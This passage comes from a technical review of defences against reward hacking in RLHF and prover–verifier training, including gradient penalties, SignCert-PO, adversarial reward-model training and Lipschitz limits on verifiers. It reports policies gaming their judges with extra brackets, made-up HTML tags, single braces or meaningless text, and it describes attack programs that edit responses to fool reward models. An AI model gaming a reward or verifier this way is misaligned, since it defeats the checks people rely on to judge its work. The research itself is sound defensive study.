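Across these and two other benchmarks, Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 significant improvements in 24 comparisons and no significant losses. That count excludes an 18-point drop with Skywork V2 and the strong KL penalty. One clustered run in that comparison failed by answering the examples in the prompt instead of the problem, which made the standard deviation so large (28.3 points) that the drop wasn't significant. Some runs on raw scores failed in the same way. For GRM, strengthening the KL penalty helped more than clustering did. ArmoRM's raw scores trained a poor policy with either penalty, and clustering fixed this.

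Clustering makes a reward less smooth in the Lipschitz sense, because the reward is constant within a cluster and jumps by a whole unit between clusters, however similar the responses on either side are. The improvements with GRM and ArmoRM therefore came from ignoring small differences, without any limit on how abruptly the reward can change.

### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the judge unchanged and alter how the policy learns. They suspect that a policy that hacks its reward has often climbed a narrow peak, where a slight change in the response would lose the reward. Let $\phi$ be the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ its average reward. The policy maximizes

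$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

R1 and R2 penalize a discriminator's gradient with respect to its input, whereas the penalty discussed here acts on the policy's gradient with respect to the policy's own weights. The judge's score can therefore still change as sharply with its input as it did before.

Two propositions connect the penalty to the judge's accuracy. They apply to a policy whose output is a point in a continuous space, equal to a mean plus normally distributed noise $Z$. Assume that the judge's slope changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance. At a flat maximum, small changes to the weights cost little reward, so shifting the mean by up to some distance $D$ lowers the average reward by at most a small amount $\ell$. According to the first proposition, the judge's slope at the mean is then at most

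$$G=\frac{\ell}{D}+\frac{cD}{2}+c\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

Therefore, the policy rarely produces two outputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other whose rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K/\delta>G$, the probability of such a pair is at most $2P(\|Z\|>r)$, with $r=(K/\delta-G)/c$. The bound is loose, and because $\|Z\|$ is typically close to its average, it is useful only for slopes $K/\delta$ well above $2c\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$.

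The second proposition assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant $L$. Two outputs within $\delta$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the judge gives them rewards that differ by more than $K$, and $K>L\delta$, it must be overconfident. Its Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. For example, suppose the true rewards differ by at most 1 and the judge's by more than 3. The better output should win at most 73% of the time, but the judge's scores imply more than 95%, so the excess loss is at least $0.098P$.

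In this argument, sharpness is a sign of error only if the true reward is smooth. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in reasoning tasks the true reward may change abruptly, since one could argue that only a single answer deserves any reward. A suitable distance between texts is also hard to define. And the argument covers only errors that come from sharpness. If the judge has a flat but wrong maximum, the penalty could lead the policy there and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring, although Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this in their experiments.

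To apply the penalty, they avoid second derivatives, much as Lin, Yang and colleagues did for R1 and R2:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the policy's loss, which is lower when the reward is higher.
2. Shift the weights by $\varepsilon g$, which makes the policy slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ at the shifted weights, using the same responses and rewards.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with $g+\gamma(g'-g)/\varepsilon$.

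The fraction $(g'-g)/\varepsilon$ approximates half the gradient of $\|g\|^2$. In the math experiments, both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g'$, the gradient at the slightly worse weights, apart from limits on the size of the gradients. Sharpness-aware minimization, an older method for finding flat minima, works in nearly the same way. The extra gradient raised the time for a policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

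Ackermann and colleagues first checked whether the gradient norm tracks the reward model's accuracy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. After each reset, the gradient norm rose sharply and then fell, and the reward model's loss on the policy's summaries fell with it. The policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the resets made almost no difference (82.0% and 82.5%).

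They tested the explicit penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and on grade-school math. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons and judged the final win rates. The policies were Qwen models, and each reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as its policy.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
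| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty, used without any KL penalty, performed best at every model size. Ackermann and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure twice with the middle-sized model. The gradient penalty beat the ordinary KL penalty both times, but resets beat the gradient penalty in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

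For the math problems, the judge was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It received the correct answer and rated each solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The next table compares policies trained with this judge with those trained using a rule that checks the answer exactly.

| Training | 0.5 billion, rule | 0.5 billion, model judge | 1.5 billion, rule | 1.5 billion, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
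| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost almost all its ability, even though the judge had the correct answers. The smaller policy exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as this hacking began, as the theory predicts.

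These results are encouraging, but they support the method more than the theory. The judge's ratings are whole numbers, which violates the theory's assumption of a gradually changing slope. The penalty also improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points with the exact rule, where there was no judge to fool. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the unregularized policy concentrating too much on easy formatting points, but the penalty may also just make optimization more effective. The comparison also slightly favours the new method. They did not tune the strength of either penalty on these problems, and they report trying a second learning rate only for the gradient penalty and for training without regularization. The larger policy was the same size as its judge and from the same family, and its figures come from single runs.

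### Discounting advantages that could easily flip

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also leave the reward model unchanged, but focus on whether it gets the sign of each advantage right. If the sign is wrong, training makes a bad response more likely. They ask how far the reward model's head would have to change before the sign flips.

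Suppose the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and let $\bar h$ be the average of their hidden states. The advantage of response $j$ is $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\tau$ can change this advantage by at most $\tau\|h_j-\bar h\|$, so the smallest change that can flip its sign has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

The method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst value over all changes of length up to $\varepsilon$, which is $(1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j)A_j$. For example, if two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and their hidden states lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the average, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.05. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the nearer response's advantage falls to 0.4 and the farther one's falls to −0.5, so training discourages the farther response. The program sets $\varepsilon$ for each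 batch so that the advantages of a fixed share of the responses change sign.

SignCert-PO does almost the opposite of a Lipschitz limit, which prevents large slopes. The ratio $\Delta_j$ is the slope of the score between the group's average and the response, measured in the space of hidden states. SignCert-PO treats a score as unreliable when this slope is small, meaning that the response differs greatly from the others but scores only a little higher or lower. The head gives mostly little weight to the features that make such a response unusual, and a small error in its weights could make those features affect the score much more.

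Ono and colleagues compared the method with Dr.GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, and with two earlier defences against reward hacking, BSPO and AdvPO. The table shows how often the policy's response beat a reference response.

| Task and policy | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
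| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six rows. In the other, it did clearly worse than BSPO and no better than Dr.GRPO. Its lead was largest for the smallest policy and small for the 3-billion-parameter ones. In the main summarization test, Dr.GRPO's reward kept rising while the gold model's score collapsed, and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50%, no better than guessing. With SignCert-PO, that accuracy stayed at about 60%.

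SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a very weak penalty of 0.001, the gold model's score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method by the gold model's win rate, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown. Each reward model started from the same kind of base model as the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama worked on both this study and the one on gradient penalties, so the two aren't fully independent.

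### Training the judge against small changes

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) changes the reward model instead of the policy's update. It studies reward models together with two kinds of search model because all three score texts and fail in the same observable way, by scoring a bad text above a good one. To attack a reward model, a program repeatedly edits the rejected response, keeping the edits that raise its score most. The program stops when the rejected response outscores the chosen one, or after 512 rounds.

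One of their defences is close to the gradient penalties for GANs. It adds a small vector $d$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, to the vectors $e$ that represent the text's tokens inside the network. A single gradient step chooses $d$ to raise the reward model's loss $\mathcal L$, and the reward model then trains on both the original and the disturbed text. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst possible disturbance gives

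$$\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(e+d)\approx\mathcal L(e)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_e\mathcal L(e)\|$$

The training therefore approximately penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but it doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant of the score. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient is the slope of the gap between the two scores multiplied by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$. At a gap of 5 this factor is 0.007, so the reward model can be very steep where it is already confident and correct. The weights that Roth and colleagues derived for GANs shrink in the same way.

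Other defences use edited texts. The program swaps characters, deletes words, replaces tokens or inserts an unrelated sentence, and the reward model pays a penalty proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\;r(\text{edited})-r(\text{original})\big)^2$$

The penalty applies only when the edited text scores higher than the original. This would suit a verifier better than requiring smoothness everywhere, because a verifier's score has to fall sharply when an edit changes one digit of a correct solution. The penalty could do harm if an edit repaired a mistake, though random edits rarely repair one.

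Tamber and colleagues found that protecting a reward model against one kind of attack often did not protect it against others. For example, neither perturbing the token vectors nor training on replaced words protected well against inserted sentences. A reward model can thus be fairly smooth around each text it has seen and still give a higher score when an irrelevant sentence is added. Training the models to score paraphrases similarly, which comes closest to smoothness with respect to meaning, made them only slightly more robust.

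The best protection came from combining perturbed token embeddings with character and word edits, token replacements and inserted sentences. Reward models trained with combined methods also reduced reward hacking in RLHF and produced better-aligned language models. These results support training a judge to resist small changes, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the embedding perturbations, which are the part that resembles a gradient penalty.

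## Whether a Lipschitz limit on a verifier would improve prover training

No published experiment appears to have trained provers against verifiers that differ only in a limit on slope, such as a gradient penalty or spectral normalization. The adversarial training of reward models by Tamber and colleagues comes closest. We therefore argue from theory and related experiments. The error bound, the numerical examples without a named source and the proposed experiment below are our own inferences.

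Tamber and colleagues counted the edits an attacker needed to make a reward model score a rejected response above the chosen one. The defence closest to a gradient penalty was perturbing the token vectors during training. It raised the average count from 98 to 148 for simple character and word edits, and from 94 to 123 for token swaps guided by the reward model's gradient. About 90% of these attacks still succeeded eventually.

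The RLHF experiments tested only reward models trained with several defences at once. They compared an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on such a reward model with one trained on an ordinary reward model, using the same KL coefficient. The policy trained on the defended reward model won about 46% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%. It also drifted less from its starting point, but the advantage was small.

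### What a limit would guarantee

Suppose a verifier $V$ gives scores between 0 and 1, and $q(y)$ is the true correctness of a solution $y$. On a trusted set of solutions, which people have checked, the verifier's error is at most $e$. Let $V$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ and $q$ have Lipschitz constant $M$. If $x$ is the trusted solution nearest to $y$, at distance $r$, then

$$|V(y)-q(y)|\le |V(y)-V(x)|+|V(x)-q(x)|+|q(x)-q(y)|\le e+(L+M)\,r$$

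Between $x$ and $y$, the score can change by at most $Lr$ and the truth by at most $Mr$, so the error can grow by at most $(L+M)r$. With $e=0.05$ and $L=M=1$, the error is at most 0.25 at a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 0.475, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful, because a score between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1.

The best theoretical argument for a Lipschitz limit is that, without one, a prover might find a badly mis-scored solution very close to a trusted one. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't change how the verifier scores a text.

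Experiments on images support the idea that sharp rewards are often wrong. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that sharper rewards correlated with lower human preference (−0.80 and −0.67 for two reward models). Its method therefore trains the image generator on the lowest reward within a small distance of each image, which removes narrow peaks in the reward. This suits images because a slightly altered picture usually shows the same thing. If a verifier scored solutions this way, it might reject nearly every correct one, because an incorrect solution is almost always close by.

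The bound also gives no guarantee about solutions far from the trusted set, where known exploits often lie. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned verifier by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text. Neither resembles a checked solution by any sensible measure, so even a very smooth verifier could give both a high score.

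### One digit can make a solution wrong

If two solutions are 0.05 apart, one correct and the other with a wrong digit, a verifier needs a Lipschitz constant of at least $1/0.05=20$ to score them 1 and 0. With a limit of 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.05, so the verifier might give them 0.525 and 0.475.

True correctness changes just as abruptly, so $M$ is at least 20 too. We can remove $M$ from the bound by comparing an incorrect solution only with trusted incorrect ones. Its score is then at most $e+Lr$. But suppose the trusted set also contains a correct solution at distance $d$ from an incorrect one. The verifier's scores for these two must differ by at least $1-2e$, so $L\ge(1-2e)/d$. The bound then stays below 1/2 only if

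$$r<\frac{1/2-e}{L}\le\frac d2$$

A global limit can therefore guarantee the rejection of wrong solutions only within half the distance between right and wrong ones. If that distance is a single digit, the guarantee covers almost nothing new.

*Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) acknowledges that changing one token can flip correctness, so a verifier of code or formal mathematics isn't Lipschitz in token space. It assumes instead that a scorer is Lipschitz in the average of a text's token vectors, where the geometry is smoother. But averaging can make the problem worse. If a wrong digit moves one token vector by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, it moves the average of 200 vectors by only 0.005. To score the two solutions one point apart, the verifier would need a Lipschitz constant of 200, and twice that for a solution twice as long.

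The same work also assumes that a solution is correct exactly when its score exceeds some threshold. A smooth score can meet this condition, since 0.525 and 0.475 lie on opposite sides of 0.5. But a limit of 1 allows the score to change by a whole point between two solutions at a distance of 1, which may differ only in style and length. A prover could then gain twenty times as much from changing the style as from correcting the digit.

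*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a similar conflict within a single text. Its reward model scores the text after every token, and its loss penalizes the sum of squared changes between neighbouring scores. This reduces noise, since most tokens have little effect on quality, but it can make the scores less accurate at the tokens that matter. For example, a drop of 1 at the token containing an error adds 1 to the penalty, while the same drop spread evenly over ten tokens adds only 0.1. The penalty's weight has to balance noise reduction against accuracy at these tokens.

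### Choosing a distance and limiting a transformer

The numbers above depend on how we measure distance between texts. If we count edited characters, a wrong digit adds a distance of 1 and a harmless rewording may add 100. Distances between token vectors are easier to use with gradients, but they don't track correctness either. A distance based on meaning would be the most useful, but computing it requires already understanding the solutions.

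The usual verifier is also a transformer, and Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that its core operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In the simplest case, each token is a single number $x_i$, and attention computes

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}\propto\exp(a\,x_i x_j)$$

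where $a$ is a weight. At $x_i=0$, all $N$ tokens receive equal weight, and the slope is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N$$

With $a=1$, the slope is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. A small change in the first token shifts the weights towards one of the others, and the effect grows with the square of their distance from the first.

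*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this a minor limitation, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but the constant may be large. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), it scales with the square root of the text's length. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that uses distances instead of dot products and has a finite constant for inputs of any size. Their bound on that constant, when changes are measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, still grows slightly faster than the square root of the length.

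Normalization layers cause a separate problem. A layer that rescales every vector to length 1 has a slope of 100 at a vector of length 0.01. It also cancels any rescaling just before it, so applying spectral normalization to the preceding weight matrix may have no effect. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalization can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so multiplying those norms gives no valid bound on the constant. The proof does not cover layer normalization, which language models typically use.

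Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers that do have a guaranteed limit. They made four main changes:

- They removed the normalization layers.
- They divided the dot products in attention by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.
- In a network with $N$ residual layers, they replaced the usual sum $x+\text{block}(x)$ with $\frac{N-1}{N}x+\frac1N\text{block}(x)$, which is 1-Lipschitz if the block is.
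- They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each update.

The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of held-out tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard architecture) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
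| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A limit small enough to be useful nearly halved the accuracy. Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as much text and a bound too large to guarantee anything useful. The true constant may be far smaller than that bound. The largest activation in the matching network was 160 on a test batch, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case. On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, a model with a bound below 2 did better than a published baseline, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The limits also stabilized training of the modified architecture, which diverged without them.

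Their choice of distance shows how hard it is to satisfy both requirements. They cap the size of each token vector and measure the distance between two texts by the token that changes most. A wrong digit is then a large change however long the solution is, so even a 1-Lipschitz verifier might separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. But two texts that differ in every word are hardly further apart than two that differ in one. Almost every new solution is therefore far from the trusted set, which makes the error bound useless.

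Verifiers usually start from a pre-trained language model with standard attention and normalization, so enforcing a global Lipschitz limit would mean pre-training a different network. That network would probably be less capable, and Kirchner and colleagues found that the weakest verifiers trained poor provers. A gradient penalty on the token vectors would work with an existing model, but it would constrain the slope only at the sampled texts.

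### Smaller scores can leave the update unchanged

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) points out that any $L$-Lipschitz function is a rescaled 1-Lipschitz function. If a verifier's Lipschitz constant is finite, dividing its scores by a large enough number will therefore meet any limit. In a GAN, this rescaling would shrink the generator's gradient, but, as in imitation learning, it would not affect a prover whose training divides advantages by their spread.

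GRPO, in the form given by *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), computes the advantage of solution $k$ as

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by 0.1, so the factor cancels. The table uses the four scores from the first section's example. In the last two rows, the highest score was due to a narrow error, and a limit has lowered it from 0.9 to 0.4.

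| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C | Solution D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantages | 1.26 | 0.32 | −0.63 | −0.95 |
| All scores multiplied by 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Advantages | 1.26 | 0.32 | −0.63 | −0.95 |
| Error in A removed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantages | 0.15 | 1.32 | −0.44 | −1.02 |

*Residual Advantage* (2026) lists $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ as its setting. With this value, the first two sets of advantages differ by about 0.003%.

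This kind of normalization is common with learned judges. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies it to its verifier's rewards, and Kim and Lee use it in their prover–verifier game. Tamber and colleagues also divide rewards by their spread, so smaller scores alone can't explain the benefit of their robust reward models.

Some algorithms don't divide by the spread, including the Dr.GRPO variant used by Ackermann and colleagues. There, the scale matters. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, multiplying the reward by 0.1 gives

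$$0.1\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=0.1\,(r-10\beta\,\mathrm{KL})$$

If a verifier meets a Lipschitz limit by dividing its scores by ten, the prover's optimum is the same as with the original scores and a KL penalty ten times as strong. The prover might hack its reward less, but a stronger KL penalty would have the same effect. Flatter scores can also slow learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the policy's gradient that shrinks as the variance of its rewards falls.

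A few language models do learn from their judge's gradient. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes one trained on puzzles such as Sudoku. The model turns random noise into token vectors over several steps and chooses tokens only at the end. A learned critic uses the unfinished vectors to predict whether the final answer will pass an automatic check, and the critic's gradient passes back into the language model.

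This setup is close to a GAN, since the inputs are continuous and the critic's slope directly determines the update. Han, Hu and Liu clip the size of the policy's gradient and give the critic extra training when it becomes less accurate, but they don't limit the critic's slope. If gradient penalties help anywhere in language-model training, they are most likely to help here.

### A verifier should not end up flat

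The R1 and R2 gradient penalties suit a GAN because its ideal discriminator ends up flat, but a verifier has to keep scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones, however good the prover becomes.

To see the conflict, suppose a correct and an incorrect solution lie at a distance $d$ along some direction, and the verifier's score has slope $k$ in that direction. With the Bradley–Terry loss and a zero-centred penalty, the verifier minimizes

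$$-\log\sigma(kd)+\frac{\gamma}{2}k^2$$

The minimum is where $d\,\sigma(-kd)=\gamma k$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $d=1$, the gap between the two scores is 1.63, so the verifier gives the correct solution an 84% chance of being better. With the same penalty and $d=0.05$, the gap is 0.012 and the chance is 50.3%. The penalty leaves the verifier able to detect large differences but almost unable to detect small ones, such as a wrong digit.

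The convergence proof for R1 and R2 doesn't cover such a verifier, and training in rounds already prevents the circling that these penalties damp. Penalizing only slopes above a positive limit would do less harm than pushing all slopes toward 0, which also worked poorly for Blondé and colleagues. The limit would still have to be high enough for the verifier to detect the smallest errors that matter.

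### Limits that keep right and wrong apart

Most of these objections apply to a limit on every change in score. A better-designed penalty could require similar scores only for solutions that are equally correct. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested something close to this on reward models. They paraphrased each response $y$ automatically to get $\tilde y$ and minimized

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

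where $s$ is the score that people gave and $\alpha=10$. The reward model is still free to score a good response far above a bad one that differs by a single word.

The tests used RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, and versions of it with changes that should not affect the ranking, such as added punctuation, typos or renamed variables. The arrows show the change from an ordinary reward model to a penalized one.

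| Type of comparison | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original comparisons in all four categories but raised it on the altered ones in three. Some of the original accuracy may have come from shortcuts. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the incorrect one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A prover could exploit a shortcut like this without getting better at maths.

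When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, or to choose responses for fine-tuning, the penalized model led to better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons. But Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave only weak and inconsistent protection. The results may differ because Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested alterations designed in advance, while Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that fooled the particular reward model. Training a prover for thousands of steps is more like that search.

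Another option is to limit the slope in a space where distance reflects meaning. Ackermann and colleagues, whose theory assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, suggest the hidden states of the language model being trained. For a reward model with a linear head $w$, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the hidden state is $\|w\|$, which is easy to limit. But limiting $\|w\|$ achieves little if the rest of the network can still change. Hong and colleagues found that $\|w\|$ hardly grew during training, while the hidden states moved apart. If the network below the head is fixed instead, it must already do most of the verifier's task by placing correct and incorrect solutions far apart.

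A semantic space could still help detect when the error bound no longer applies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model whose compressed internal representation is meant to discard features unrelated to people's preferences. It then checks for reward hacking by estimating how likely a response is to be an outlier in that space. This estimate is a practical version of the distance $r$ and needs no limit on the slope.

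A penalty could also apply at the solutions the prover is currently writing. R1 alone sometimes failed in GANs because it didn't constrain the discriminator on generated images, and a penalty on only the verifier's original training data could fail for the same reason. Two methods correct reward models on a policy's own outputs, though they lower the scores there instead of the gradients. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find responses that score well but are probably bad, adds about 1,000 of them to the training data as losing responses, and retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, this attack no longer worked. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low rewards to a policy that exploits it, while keeping its predictions accurate on the original comparisons.

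These methods can correct the verifier's errors on inputs at any distance from the trusted set, including single braces and meaningless text. It is still unknown whether limiting the verifier's slope at those inputs would stop the prover from finding a new error nearby.

### An experiment that would decide

The prover–verifier game of Kim and Lee would be a practical starting point because their code is public and their models are small, with 1.5 billion parameters in the verifier and 7 billion in the prover. Every prover would start from the same weights and get the same problems, and only the verifier's training would change.

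| Change to the verifier | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | baseline |
| All scores multiplied by 0.1 | whether the scale of the scores matters |
| Penalty on slopes above a limit at the training solutions, with three different limits | whether smoothness helps, and how much |
| The same penalty at the prover's latest solutions | whether the location matters |
| Penalty on score differences between paraphrases | whether smoothness within each class is enough |
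| Strong dropout or weight decay | whether any method that reduces overfitting works as well |

The provers must also stay equally close to their starting point. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty, while other regularizers have often been dropped in later models. A Lipschitz limit would therefore have to provide a benefit that a stronger KL penalty doesn't. Tamber and colleagues used the same KL coefficient for every reward model, but the policies still drifted by different amounts. Here, the program would adjust the coefficient during training so that all provers had the same measured divergence at each step.

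The main outcome would be the number of updates a sneaky prover needs before half of its incorrect solutions pass. Since a limit changes the scale of the scores, each verifier would need its own threshold, set so that 90% of correct held-out solutions pass. *From Accuracy to Robustness* made a similar measurement, comparing the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgements on 1,000 problems at each checkpoint. The two diverged after about 450 iterations.

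Two other measurements would show the drawbacks of a delay. The first is false acceptance, the share of incorrect solutions that pass, counted separately for ordinary mistakes, single wrong digits and solutions that fooled the other verifiers. The second is the helpful prover's accuracy, since even a verifier that can't be fooled is of little use if the prover can't learn from it. The experimenters should also measure the verifier's slope at the prover's solutions, to check that each penalty reduced it.

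Each condition would need several runs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used five random seeds from the same starting checkpoint in an experiment that separated gains in verifier reward from gains in correctness. The task was simple enough for a program to label every answer. The model replaced six digits with pairs of digits, and the flawed verifier checked only the last pair. A version of this task with a learned verifier would make an easy pilot, because its smallest possible errors are known exactly.

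If tighter limits delay exploitation longer than dropout and weight decay do, without making the verifier accept more wrong digits or the helpful prover less accurate, then smoothness itself helps. If dropout and weight decay do just as well, the benefit comes from less overfitting, and the simpler methods are preferable. If only the paraphrase penalty works, a verifier should be smooth within each class but not between them. Repeating the runs without dividing advantages by their spread would show how much of any remaining effect comes from the scale of the scores.
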